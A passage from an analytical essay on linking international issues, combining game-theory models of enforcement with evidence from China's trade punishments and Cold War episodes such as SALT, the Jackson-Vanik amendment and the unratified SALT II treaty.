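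The states could also overlook isolated incidents. If they respond to an island alarm only when there was another the year before, but still respond at once to a missile alarm, the linked agreements run for about 19 years before the first suspension, instead of 4.6. But either state can then send its boats to the island every other year without consequences. Forgiveness works well if most alarms are honest mistakes, but badly if the temptation to cheat is strong, and that temptation was the reason for linking the island to another issue.

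Thomas found that firms do best when they punish an apparent breach no more than is needed to deter cheating, because bad luck will trigger punishments even when no firm cheats. Firms that link two noisy markets can respond more mildly when only one does badly and more harshly when both do. A firm that cheats in one market then risks the harsher punishment if the other market also has a bad year.

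This scheme doesn't help much when one market is noisy and the other is clear. The extra punishment applies only when both go wrong, and a clear market never goes wrong by accident, so a firm that cheats only in the noisy market doesn't risk it. If the noisy market is too noisy to sustain any cooperation by itself, linkage may be possible but unprofitable, because frequent shocks there would disrupt the clear market. Two rivals who can verify a missile agreement fairly well but constantly misread each other over territory are in a similar position. Going by Thomas's results, they would gain little from linking the two issues.

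An agreement can also end because opinion at home changes, even without cheating or misunderstanding. Vaaßen describes a model by Ngo Van Long and colleagues in which politicians sign an agreement before they know how voters will react to it. If the agreement covers two issues and voters come to hate one half, the government must either put up with that half or give up both. Van Long and colleagues found that linking the issues is worthwhile only when three conditions all hold. Vaaßen extended the model to shocks that affect both countries at once, such as a worldwide turn towards protectionism, and found that these make linking even less attractive.

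### Substitutes and complements

The worked example added the values of the two agreements together, which assumes that neither value depends on the other agreement. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls such issues separable and finds that linking them only moves spare enforcement power from one to the other. If the issues are substitutes, meaning that each matters less when the other agreement is in place, linkage creates additional enforcement power. If they are complements, meaning that each agreement is worth more alongside the other, linkage reduces it.

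A hotline and a missile-warning system may be substitutes, since either reduces the danger of a mistaken attack. Suppose each is worth 4 a year alone, the two together are worth only 6 a year, and cheating on either brings a single payoff of 5. With d = 0.5, a state that keeps both agreements gets 12. If it can cheat on one and keep the other, it gets 5 from cheating plus 8 from the remaining agreement, or 13, so it cheats. If cheating on one would end both, the most it can get is 10, by cheating on both at once, so it cooperates. Linkage deters cheating here because losing both safeguards hurts a state much more than losing one.

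Limits on warheads and the inspections that check them are complements. Suppose each is again worth 4 alone, but together they are worth 10 a year, and cheating on either brings 11. Keeping both is worth 20. Cheating on one brings 11 plus 8, or 19, so a state would not cheat on only one. But cheating on both brings 22, so a government that controls both will cheat on both. Spagnolo's remedy is to delegate the issues to independent national agencies. An agency that controls only the inspections can't also cheat on the limits, so it compares 19 with 20 and cooperates. The remedy works only if the agencies are truly independent, and a president or a party leadership may be unwilling to give that independence to officials who deal with nuclear weapons.

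Other economists use the same words differently. Limão finds that linkage promotes more cooperation on both issues when the policies are "strategic complements", a term that here describes how governments' policy choices affect one another. Limão's example is a tariff on cars and an environmental tax on oil. When the policies are independent in a government's aims, Limão agrees with Spagnolo that linkage only shifts enforcement from one issue to the other.

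*Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (Spagnolo 1999) also qualifies the finding that linking identical markets gains firms nothing. Bernheim and Whinston assumed that a firm values every extra unit of profit equally. But managers often care more about avoiding a very bad year than about having a very good one, which makes even unrelated markets behave somewhat like substitutes. Governments may be similar. A leader who could survive the collapse of either a trade agreement or an arms agreement might not survive losing both in the same year.

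Most outside disputes have little effect on how much a shared risk matters. A quarrel over human rights, for example, doesn't make accidental nuclear war more or less harmful. The separable case therefore seems the best guide to such pairs of issues, and in that case linkage can support cooperation on the political issue only by weakening the agreement on the risk.

### Do political quarrels spread in practice?

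Most of the statistical evidence comes from trade, because governments record it in detail every year. China often warns governments that meeting the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom it regards as a separatist, will harm trade. *Paying a Visit* (Fuchs and Klann, 2010) tests whether countries exported less to China than expected after their leaders met him, using data on 159 countries from 1991 to 2008. The expected exports come from a gravity model, the standard way to predict trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them.

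From 2002 to 2008, countries whose head of state or government met the Dalai Lama saw their exports to China fall by 8.1% or 16.9% on average, depending on the estimation method. Most of the fall was in machinery and transport equipment, and the effect disappeared in the second year after the meeting. Fuchs and Klann found no such effect between 1991 and 2001. They split the data at 2002 because Hu Jintao became party leader that year, but China had also just joined the World Trade Organization, so the data can't show why the punishments began when they did.

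A government that already trades little with China may feel freer to meet the Dalai Lama, which could make the meeting look like the cause of low exports. To deal with this, Fuchs and Klann used the number of Tibet support groups in each country and the Dalai Lama's travel schedule, both of which make a meeting more likely but should not otherwise affect trade. It is harder to account for governments that may avoid the meeting because they expect severe punishment. When the threat works, there is no fall in exports to measure, so the average punishment is a poor measure of how much the threat changes behaviour.

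The punishments roughly resemble the short suspensions in the model, except that they often ended with a concession. Chinese trade delegations avoided France in early 2009 after President Nicolas Sarkozy met the Dalai Lama. Relations recovered after France declared that it recognised Tibet as part of China, and China soon sent another delegation. A punishment that ends with a concession may last a few months or several years, depending on how soon the other government gives in.

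Davis, Fuchs and Johnson (2017), in *State Control and the Effects of Foreign Relations on Bilateral Trade*, studied whether political disputes affect the trade of state-owned and private firms differently. They compared each group's imports into China from 1993 to 2012 with an index of hostile acts by foreign governments, compiled by computer from news reports and weighted by severity. A 1% rise in the index for a country was associated with a 0.12% fall in state-owned firms' imports from that country a year later. Private firms' imports did not change significantly.

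Davis and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with the quarrel of 2010, when Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Their index for Japan rose by 218%, and from this they predict a 26.2% fall in state firms' imports. They reached that figure by multiplying the effect of a 1% change by 218, but their equation is in logarithms, so a rise this large implies a fall closer to 13%. They describe their findings as associations because they could not vary political relations or ownership independently.

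The comparison between kinds of firm is still persuasive, because most other causes of a fall in trade with Japan would also affect private importers. Results for other countries are mostly consistent with it. In the United States, where the state owns few firms, imports were not significantly related to any of the three measures of political relations. In India, however, hostile acts by governments reduced private imports almost as much as state imports.

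Even when a political dispute reduces trade, the damage is often temporary. *For better or worse, in sickness and in health* (2022) examined Australia's goods exports to China from 2001 to 2020 and found that short-term political shocks had no long-run effect on growth in total exports. Individual products could still have suffered serious losses. *Bilateral tensions, the trade war, and US–China trade relations* describes earlier research on political tension and trade between the United States and China as inconclusive.

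### From trade to talks on shared risks

The evidence closest to talks between governments comes from leaders' visits. Fuchs (2016), in *China's Economic Diplomacy and the Politics-Trade Nexus*, used records of foreign trips by China's president and prime minister from 1998 to 2006. The two leaders were 13.6 percentage points less likely to visit a country in a year when its government received the Dalai Lama. The following year, a visit was more likely than usual by a similar amount, apparently because the two sides were repairing relations. When the country's own president or prime minister had received him, the drop was larger and the later increase was not statistically significant.

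Some governments presumably refused to see the Dalai Lama because a Chinese visit was already planned. A Mongolian spokesman gave that as the reason in 1991. Fuchs therefore repeated the test using the Dalai Lama's travel and the Tibet support groups, as in the trade study, and still found that meetings with him reduced Chinese visits.

Talks on shared risks are probably at least as exposed to political disputes as trade is. In China, Davis and colleagues found the clearest effect on trade where the state controlled the buyer, and governments control official talks completely. Stopping talks is also less disruptive at first than stopping trade, since a state firm that gives up foreign machinery has to find another supplier or do without. And when trade stops, exporters and importers press for it to resume.

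The danger might be smaller than the trade results suggest. China could punish France by buying from Germany, but it can't reduce the risk of an accidental war with the United States by talking to another country. Many of the countries in these studies also depended on China much more than China depended on them. A rival of similar strength can retaliate, which might make China more cautious or prolong a quarrel. Visits by leaders, which often come with business deals and ceremony, are also a more obvious reward to withhold than a meeting of engineers.

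The trade evidence makes it hard to believe that political disputes stay confined to the issue that started them by default. It is weaker evidence of how long the damage to official cooperation lasts, because trade can recover through thousands of separate purchases, some by firms that never wanted to stop, while official talks resume only when both governments decide to meet.

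## Holding back arms talks to gain leverage: the United States and the Soviet Union

A government can also hold back talks before they begin. When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was offering to open SALT, the talks on long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments had planned to start the previous autumn, but the talks fell through after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided to delay the talks a little longer and see what Moscow would do for them in the meantime.

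### The argument of February 1969

Nixon explained the policy on 4 February 1969 in identical letters to his secretaries of state and defence, published in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970* (2006). He wrote that crisis in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He was content to keep cultural and scientific exchanges separate from political disputes, but on the largest issues he wanted political and military questions to advance together. Otherwise, he feared, Soviet leaders would use arms talks as a "safety valve", behaving as they liked elsewhere and then negotiating to calm the reaction. He noted that disarmament talks had followed the 1956 Soviet invasion of Hungary within nine months.

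Nixon contrasted this approach with that of his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, who he said had tried to keep conflicts elsewhere from affecting agreements. He exaggerated the difference, since Johnson had let the first date for the SALT arms talks pass because of the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Kissinger gave reporters the supporting argument two days later, in a briefing printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He said it was hard to think of any incident in the past 20 years when the balance of arms had significantly raised the danger of war, while political disputes had done so many times. An arms agreement by itself would therefore leave the main danger, and might make governments more willing to quarrel because doing so would seem safer. Later that month Nixon told the French president, Charles de Gaulle,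 that such an agreement would create "a sort of euphoria of peace" while war could still break out over the Middle East, Berlin or Vietnam.

This is an argument for substantive linkage, in Haas's sense. In his letter, Nixon disclaimed "artificial linkages", and he assured congressional leaders that progress on one issue was not "a condition" of progress on another. In private, he also saw arms talks as leverage. On 25 January he told the National Security Council that he needed help making North Vietnam change its policy, and added: "Talking on the strategic arms issues is certainly the carrot." Kissinger had already told a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks.

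Washington wanted Moscow, which supplied about 85% of North Vietnam's weapons, to press its ally towards a settlement. It also wanted the Soviet Union to persuade Egypt to accept terms with Israel after the 1967 war, and it wanted no harassment of West Berlin, a Western enclave inside communist East Germany, when a West German assembly met there in March.

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued against the policy to Kissinger over lunch on 7 February and, briefly, to Nixon. He thought that demanding political concessions before the talks might backfire, and he expected Moscow to be less likely to cause trouble in Berlin once it had a date for the talks. Nixon and Thompson both believed that conduct on one issue affected conduct on others, but Thompson expected cooperation to spread once one side started it, while Nixon expected Moscow to accept the cooperation and give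 nothing in return.

### What the delay obtained

On 14 April Kissinger showed Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, a set of talking points that Nixon had initialled. Nixon was willing to begin arms talks, but he regarded a settlement in Vietnam as "the key to everything" and would give a new peace effort about two months. The plan was to send the lawyer Cyrus Vance to Moscow to discuss arms limits and meet a North Vietnamese negotiator on the same trip. Kissinger had told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that this mission was perhaps "our best hope".

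Dobrynin asked whether the United States would refuse to enter arms talks unless the Vietnam War was settled. Kissinger answered that it would keep talking but might take measures that created "a complicated situation". He hinted at escalation in Vietnam but did not threaten to withhold the talks. Dobrynin said Moscow might recommend steps to North Vietnam but would never threaten to cut off its supplies, because China was already accusing the Soviet Union of betraying a fellow communist state. Moscow never replied to the proposal.

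By May the delay was doing harm. The Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel* (2006) includes Thompson's record of a dinner at which Dobrynin told him that the wait, together with American charges that the Soviet Union was preparing for a first strike, had caused great suspicion in Moscow. Thompson replied, on State Department instructions, that Washington hoped to discuss a date within days. Kissinger then pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed. The State Department's assurance made it harder to hold out a date as a reward.

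On 11 June 1969 the secretary of state, William Rogers, offered to start arms talks on 30 or 31 July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Moscow had done nothing visible on Vietnam to earn the offer. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*, Kissinger (1969) reported telling the Soviet ambassador the same day that there was no prospect of a summit without a Vietnam settlement. Dobrynin remarked that "we always seem to link things". Washington had replaced arms talks with a summit as the reward for progress on Vietnam.

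The Soviet government then let the July dates pass and waited until 20 October to propose starting on 17 November. The Americans had by then waited more than four months for a date, nearly as long as they had made the Soviets wait. When Dobrynin delivered the date, Nixon complained that the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam almost a year earlier and that Moscow had done nothing in return, apart from helping to settle the shape of the table at the Paris peace talks. He accepted the date anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) quotes the message from the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, that opened SALT in Helsinki. Smith said that limiting strategic arms was in both countries' interests, which is also the usual argument for keeping such talks separate from political disputes.

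The two sides made some progress on the Middle East during the delay. By April, Soviet diplomats had accepted the idea of recording an Arab-Israeli settlement in a single document, which mattered to Israel. But SALT probably had little to do with this, because Moscow had asked for the Middle East talks for its own reasons. In October, Nixon was still complaining that the Soviet position was too hard-line.

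The safety-valve argument alone would have given Nixon good reason to keep waiting while the war went on. A government that withholds talks to gain leverage, however, has reason to stop once the other side ignores the tactic. Nixon's retreat in June fits the leverage motive better, although public pressure to begin talks could also explain it. The historian David Tal writes in *SALT Begins* that Nixon still hoped during the first round to use the talks as a tool on other issues, and lost that hope only in the spring of 1970.

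### The mines at Haiphong and the Moscow summit

In 1972 the Soviet Union had reason to hold back arms talks over the war in Vietnam. On 30 March North Vietnam invaded the South with Soviet-made tanks and artillery. American bombers hit Soviet merchant ships in Haiphong in April, and on 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong and other harbours. He was due in Moscow on 22 May to sign the SALT agreements. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that the bombing and mining "threatened the entire edifice" that he and Dobrynin had been building. Nixon expected the Soviets to cancel the summit and considered cancelling it first to avoid embarrassment.

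The Soviet leaders protested but went ahead with the summit. Dobrynin's memoir describes a divided Politburo, in which some members thought it shameful to receive Nixon while American mines were closing an ally's ports. Leonid Brezhnev had strong reasons to go ahead. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and cancelling would have pushed the United States and China closer together. The West German parliament was also about to vote on a treaty that accepted Europe's post-war borders. Moscow had wanted this acceptance for years, and a new crisis might have led parliament to reject the treaty. On 26 May Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

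Both sides got the arms agreements, and Nixon did not have to give up the mining of North Vietnam's ports to get them. Kissinger had warned in June 1969 that there could be no summit without a Vietnam settlement, but the summit took place before the warring parties signed one in January 1973. The claim that crisis in one place and cooperation in another could not coexist for long also looked weaker, because the two superpowers had just managed both in the same month.

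Kissinger judged linkage more favourably. He thought Moscow had so much to lose by 1972 that it tolerated an attack on its ally's supply line, as the policy intended. This is probably the best evidence for linkage in the whole period, and Brezhnev's stake in the summit and the German treaty does seem to have restrained him. But it only kept him from breaking off relations, which was much less than Nixon had asked for in 1969. Soviet arms continued to reach North Vietnam, partly by rail through China.

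### Angola, 1975 and 1976

At the same summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles in which each side promised not to seek advantage at the other's expense. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union broke that promise in Angola, which became independent from Portugal in November 1975 in the middle of a civil war. Moscow armed one of three rival movements, and Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops to fight for it. The United States secretly funded the other two, and South Africa invaded on their side. In December, the US Senate voted to end the funding.

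That left President Gerald Ford and Kissinger, by then secretary of state, with little leverage besides SALT and an obvious motive to use it. They warned that Soviet conduct would damage relations, but did not make the arms talks depend on it. In January 1976, with the war still going on, Kissinger flew to Moscow to negotiate a second SALT treaty. He argued that limits on nuclear weapons were not a favour to Moscow that Washington could turn on and off. Ford also refused to hold back grain, which American farmers were eager to sell. In March the administration did postpone several cabinet-level meetings with Soviet officials on subjects such as energy and housing, but this did not affect the arms talks or the grain trade.

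The Soviet-backed movement won, and Cuban soldiers stayed in Angola until 1991. SALT also stalled in 1976, mainly because the two sides disagreed over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, and because Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. Angola was a lesser obstacle, though it made a treaty harder for Ford to defend in that contest.

People who have studied the episode disagree about what went wrong. Kissinger blamed Congress, which had cut off the money for Angola and, through the Jackson-Vanik amendment, taken away the offer of normal trade. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation and later wrote *Détente and Confrontation*, a standard history of the period, put more weight on how Soviet leaders saw the war. They believed they were responding to American, Chinese and South African intervention, and they noticed that Washington was asking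 them for restraint it didn't practise itself. The Office of the Historian likewise describes both governments as trying to create or exploit links between SALT, Angola, Jewish emigration and other matters. If each side thinks the other broke the rules first, each will see the withholding of arms talks as a fresh offence and have little reason to change its conduct.

### Vance against Brzezinski

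The sharpest American argument over linkage concerned a war in the Horn of Africa. Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in July 1977. The Soviet Union, which had armed Somalia, changed sides, flew weapons to Ethiopia and supported a large Cuban force there. By February 1978 the Somalis were losing. President Jimmy Carter's government was then negotiating the second SALT treaty, and his two chief foreign policy advisers disagreed about whether the war should affect the talks.

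Vance, now secretary of state, held that the treaty served American security by limiting the missiles aimed at American cities, whatever the Soviet Union did in Africa. Delaying it would therefore hurt the United States too. According to the Office of the Historian, he argued that an arms agreement far outweighed American frustration with the Soviet presence. He also thought the Somalis had brought their defeat on themselves by invading the Ogaden, which made the Horn a poor place to confront the Soviet Union. At a White House meeting in early March, he warned that Carter would lose the treaty if he pursued linkage, and that this would be the worst outcome.

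Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said it was a political fact that Americans would stop believing in détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow, if the Soviet Union and Cuba could decide a distant war by force. The Senate would then reject whatever Vance brought home. He therefore saw ignoring the Horn as the real danger to SALT, and he answered Vance that a treaty the Senate refused to ratify would also be a blemish on Carter's record. He made a similar case to the Soviet side. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1978) records him "getting angry" on 1 March as he warned of the damage the war could do to US-Soviet relations that year.

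Brzezinski's first choice had been to pressure Moscow directly. The National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980* summarises a meeting of 22 February at which he proposed sending an aircraft carrier to the region and building closer ties with China to "raise the cost of involvement for the Soviets and Cubans". Vance and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, opposed the carrier.

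Vance could accept Brzezinski's forecast that Soviet behaviour would lead the Senate to reject the treaty and still object to his sharing it with reporters, because it gave senators who disliked the treaty a better reason to vote against it. But Vance had no good answer to the possibility that the treaty would fail even if Brzezinski said nothing. He argued for the treaty on its merits, and it could serve the American interest only if the Senate approved it.

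Carter was ambiguous about whether arms talks depended on other disputes. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his instructions to Vance, which said that the United States would "negotiate SALT on its own terms" but could not pursue it in isolation from the rest of the relationship. A Soviet official reading that would not have known whether the talks were at risk. Moscow's position was similarly ambiguous. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter (1978) quoted *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, as giving arms limitation "a special position", and noted that this belief had made Soviet leaders especially angry when Carter wrote to the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Apparently they thought a president who wanted SALT should have kept quiet about human rights.

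The talks went on, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. In the Horn, Ethiopian and Cuban troops drove the Somalis out and stopped at the border, as Moscow and Ethiopia had said they would. Washington got this result without sending the carrier or holding back SALT, though the Cubans stayed in Ethiopia for years. Brzezinski later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He was right that support for the treaty was fragile, but the Senate set it aside only after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, a much bigger shock than the war in the Horn. Nobody can show that the treaty would have failed without the invasion of Afghanistan.

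### Poland and the talks that Reagan delayed

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981, under heavy Soviet pressure, and arrested thousands of members of the independent trade union Solidarity. President Ronald Reagan had two sets of nuclear talks to consider. Negotiations on medium-range missiles in Europe had opened in Geneva two weeks earlier, and talks on long-range missiles, which he had renamed START, had no date yet.

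Reagan delayed the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons but continued the talks on medium-range missiles. At the end of December 1981 he announced measures against the Soviet Union that included a ban on flights by its airline, limits on sales of oil and gas equipment and an end to several scientific exchanges. In January his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, met the Soviet foreign minister and declined to set a date for START. The talks on medium-range missiles resumed that same month after a holiday break.

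Reagan delayed START over Poland but kept negotiating about missiles in Europe, a choice that had little to do with which weapons were more dangerous. The European allies had agreed to accept new American missiles on the understanding that Washington would negotiate about them at the same time, and huge crowds were already marching against the missiles. If Reagan had walked out of those talks, he might have lost the deployment. Delaying START did him little harm because his officials had not yet settled what to propose. He also let grain sales continue, having lifted Carter's embargo only that spring.

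START opened on 29 June 1982, while Poland was still under martial law and Solidarity was banned. Martial law formally lasted until July 1983. The delay may have satisfied allies and voters who wanted some response, but it won no visible concession from Moscow, which cared far more about communist rule in Poland than about six months of arms talks.

### Did linkage win Soviet concessions?

Berlin is the strongest candidate for a case where holding back arms talks worked. In September 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to guarantee civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin, which it had used for years to apply pressure. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that progress on SALT and a summit depended partly on Berlin. But West Germany had also refused to ratify its treaty with Moscow until there was a satisfactory agreement on the city. That link was probably stronger, because both issues belonged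 to the same German settlement and Moscow badly wanted the treaty. It worked as a package deal, and all the governments involved could deliver what they promised.

Vietnam was a much less promising subject for a bargain. Historians who have worked in Soviet archives, notably Ilya Gaiduk, find that Moscow had limited influence on North Vietnam despite all its aid, because the North Vietnamese could play the Soviet Union and China against each other. So Moscow could supply only part of what Washington wanted, and would risk losing face throughout the communist world by doing so. In return, Washington was offering talks that the United States also wanted.

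The Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that Nixon would hold out for long. The United States had stopped building land-based long-range missiles at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was adding more every month. The Soviet Union passed the American total around the time the talks opened, and the 1972 freeze allowed it about 1,600. An early freeze would therefore have suited Washington better than a late one. Nixon was also under pressure at home. In his February letter he mentioned the "strong views held by many in this country" in favour of talks, and in August 1969 the Senate split evenly over whether to build missile defences.

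Waiting also made the shared risk harder to reduce. American engineers spent those months testing missiles that could each drop several warheads on separate targets, and the first entered service in June 1970. A ban would have been easier to check before the tests were finished. Nixon showed little interest in one, so earlier talks might have changed nothing, but the delay made a ban less likely.

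The Soviet government also needed the talks, but it learned to hide this. In May 1969, Dobrynin told Thompson that American newspapers had been describing the Soviets as eager to begin because their economy was under strain. His superiors disliked this so much that more than a month earlier they had ordered him to stop raising the subject.

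## How legislatures tie issues together

Nixon could drop his linkage once it stopped being useful, and by June 1969 he had dropped most of it. Links that a legislature makes are harder to undo. A government that wants to keep cooperation on a shared risk separate from its other disputes may need lawmakers to ratify a treaty, fund a programme or permit a trade concession, and they can refuse because of something else the rival has done.

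### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A national leader negotiates with foreigners at one table and with party leaders, agencies and interest groups at a second table at home, and an agreement needs support at both. A government's win-set is all the agreements that would win enough support at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also get a government better terms because its negotiators can truthfully say they can't concede more. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

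The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Suppose 70 senators favour an arms treaty on its merits, but four of them are angry with the other country: one about troops in Cuba, one about a war in Africa, one about emigration and one about spying. If those four vote no, the treaty gets 66 votes and fails, even though very few senators thought any one of these disputes should stop it.

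Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader breaks a promise because people at home won't approve it. The other government may not believe the excuse. In the repeated games described earlier, a lost vote would then act like a false alarm and trigger punishment even though the leader never meant to cheat.

Division at home can also help governments cooperate. At an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, Carter promised to free American oil prices, which Congress had resisted, while West Germany and Japan promised measures to speed up growth. Each government contained a minority that already wanted what the foreigners were asking for, and the summit gave that minority more influence. Foreign negotiators find fewer such allies on arms control. Putnam notes that people at home are unlikely to complain that a treaty cuts the opponent's arms too much, so the pressure on a negotiator comes mostly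 from hard-liners.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay part of its debt for American supplies in the Second World War, and in return the United States would charge Soviet goods the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods. President Nixon could not lower the tariffs without Congress.

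Two months earlier, the Soviet government had imposed a tax on emigrants with higher education, many of them Jews who hoped to move to Israel. The tax sometimes exceeded ten years' salary, according to The Forward. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

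Jackson's amendment had an effect on Soviet policy long before it became law. On 20 March 1973, four days after he introduced it in the new Congress, the Politburo discussed the tax. Brezhnev had never much liked the tax and worried that it was harming trade with the United States. Soviet officials soon stopped collecting it. Jackson also wanted freer emigration, and in December 1973 the House passed the trade bill with his condition included.

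Kissinger then tried to settle the matter with private assurances. Soviet leaders had told him that they would not punish people for applying to leave, and in October 1974 he put this in a letter to Jackson. In exchange, Jackson would let the president waive the condition. But Jackson wrote back that he would consider 60,000 emigrants a year the minimum standard, and he released both letters at the White House. Within days the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied in a letter to Kissinger that Moscow had promised any number and predicted that fewer people would apply. Kissinger kept this letter from Congress, but the Soviet news agency published it on 18 December, two days before Congress finished work on the bill.

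President Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet Union had rejected the 1972 agreement. A Soviet leader could quietly let more people emigrate, but accepting a public quota from a foreign senator was much harder. Money may have mattered as much as pride. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. Congress had just capped new government export credits to them at $300 million over four years. With so little credit on offer, Moscow might have rejected the agreement even without the emigration condition.

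The dispute did not stop talks on nuclear weapons. SALT negotiators returned to work in Geneva at the end of January 1975, and an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit that July. Even trade continued. JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* reported that at least 55 American firms had signed technology agreements with the Soviet Union and that 25 had permission to open offices in Moscow.

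### Did the amendment help emigrants?

The figures below for 1970 to 1975 come from a paper in the Reagan Library, and those for 1978 and 1979 from JTA's *Jewish Emigration from the Soviet Union Sets New Record in 1979*. Other counts differ slightly.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Emigration tax; trade agreement |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow stops collecting the tax; the House passes the amendment |
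| 1974 | 20,200 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters |
| 1975 | 13,200 | The amendment becomes law; Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14,000 | |
| 1978 | 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,300 | Carter and Brezhnev sign the second SALT treaty |
| 1984 | under 1,000 | |
| 1990 | 213,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev has relaxed emigration controls |

Critics of the amendment point out that emigration fell by 62% in the two years after 1973, but about two thirds of that drop came in 1974, before the amendment became law. Moscow may have been reacting to the vote in the House. Fewer people may also have wanted to go to Israel after the war of October 1973, as Gromyko's letter suggests, though Soviet officials were harassing applicants and so are not a good source on how many people wanted to apply.

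Defenders of the amendment point to the later peaks in emigration. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* argues that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from the United States, as in 1978–79 and 1989–91. That may be right about Soviet motives, but in 1979 Moscow also wanted the Senate to approve the SALT treaty, and by 1990 Gorbachev was loosening controls on nearly everything. The amendment was in force both in 1984, when almost nobody could leave, and in 1990, when more than 200,000 people did, so it can't explain much of the difference by itself.

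Scholars still disagree about whether the amendment did more good than harm, according to Nativ Education, which cites a 2005 study by Fred Lazin. Some credit it with drawing the world's attention to Soviet Jews, while others think it hindered emigration and reduced American bargaining power. The best evidence for the amendment's defenders is that Moscow dropped the tax while lower tariffs were still on offer. After Congress passed the law and Moscow rejected the trade agreement, Soviet leaders had less to gain from letting people go, and few people got out for at least two years.

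### The treaty the Senate never voted on

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Carter never clearly had the 67 Senate votes needed to approve it. Conservatives complained that it let the Soviet Union keep heavy missiles that the United States could not match, and three liberal senators threatened to oppose it because it cut too little.

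A supporter of the SALT II treaty raised the first outside dispute. On 30 August Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba. Church, who faced a difficult re-election campaign in Idaho, said the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade stayed. The brigade had two or three thousand men and no means of reaching the United States, and officials soon concluded that Soviet troops had been on the island since 1962. On 1 October Carter told the public that the brigade was no reason to give up the treaty. Church's committee approved it nine to six in November, but the dispute had delayed it by weeks when its supporters had little time.

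In December 1979, 19 senators wrote to Carter about their doubts over the strategic arms limitation treaty. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) welcomed their praise for his five-year defence plan. The plan raised military spending, including spending on weapons, partly to win votes like theirs for the treaty. *The Ratification Premium* describes this kind of deal with other politicians as a way for dovish presidents to get past constraints at home.

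Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the floor debate on the SALT II treaty. The White House (1980) said ratification was still in the country's interest but "inappropriate at this time". The next day, in his *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter listed the delay alongside other measures against Moscow, including a halt to most new cultural and economic exchanges.

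Carter made the request, but probably to avoid a defeat rather than to link the issues himself. Putnam observes that expected rejection at home can end a negotiation without any vote. Byrd supported the treaty even as he received many letters and petitions against it from his own state, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. The arms control specialists Southerland interviewed that week for *Delay on SALT* doubted that the Senate would approve the treaty in 1980, if ever.

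How much the invasion of Afghanistan was to blame for SALT II's failure depends on the state of the treaty in mid-December 1979. People in Washington disagreed about this at the time. According to a January 1980 press report in the CIA's files, those who thought the treaty had been moribund before the invasion saw little chance of reviving it. The invasion clearly stopped the debate, and Brzezinski had warned Vance that Soviet conduct abroad would do something like this. But the treaty was already short of votes, partly because of its own terms, so SALT II is a less pure case of linkage than the 2022 climate talks.

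### Six years of keeping an unratified treaty

Both governments then kept to most of the treaty's terms anyway. Each said it would respect the limits as long as the other did. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran for president, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over the limit on missiles with several warheads.

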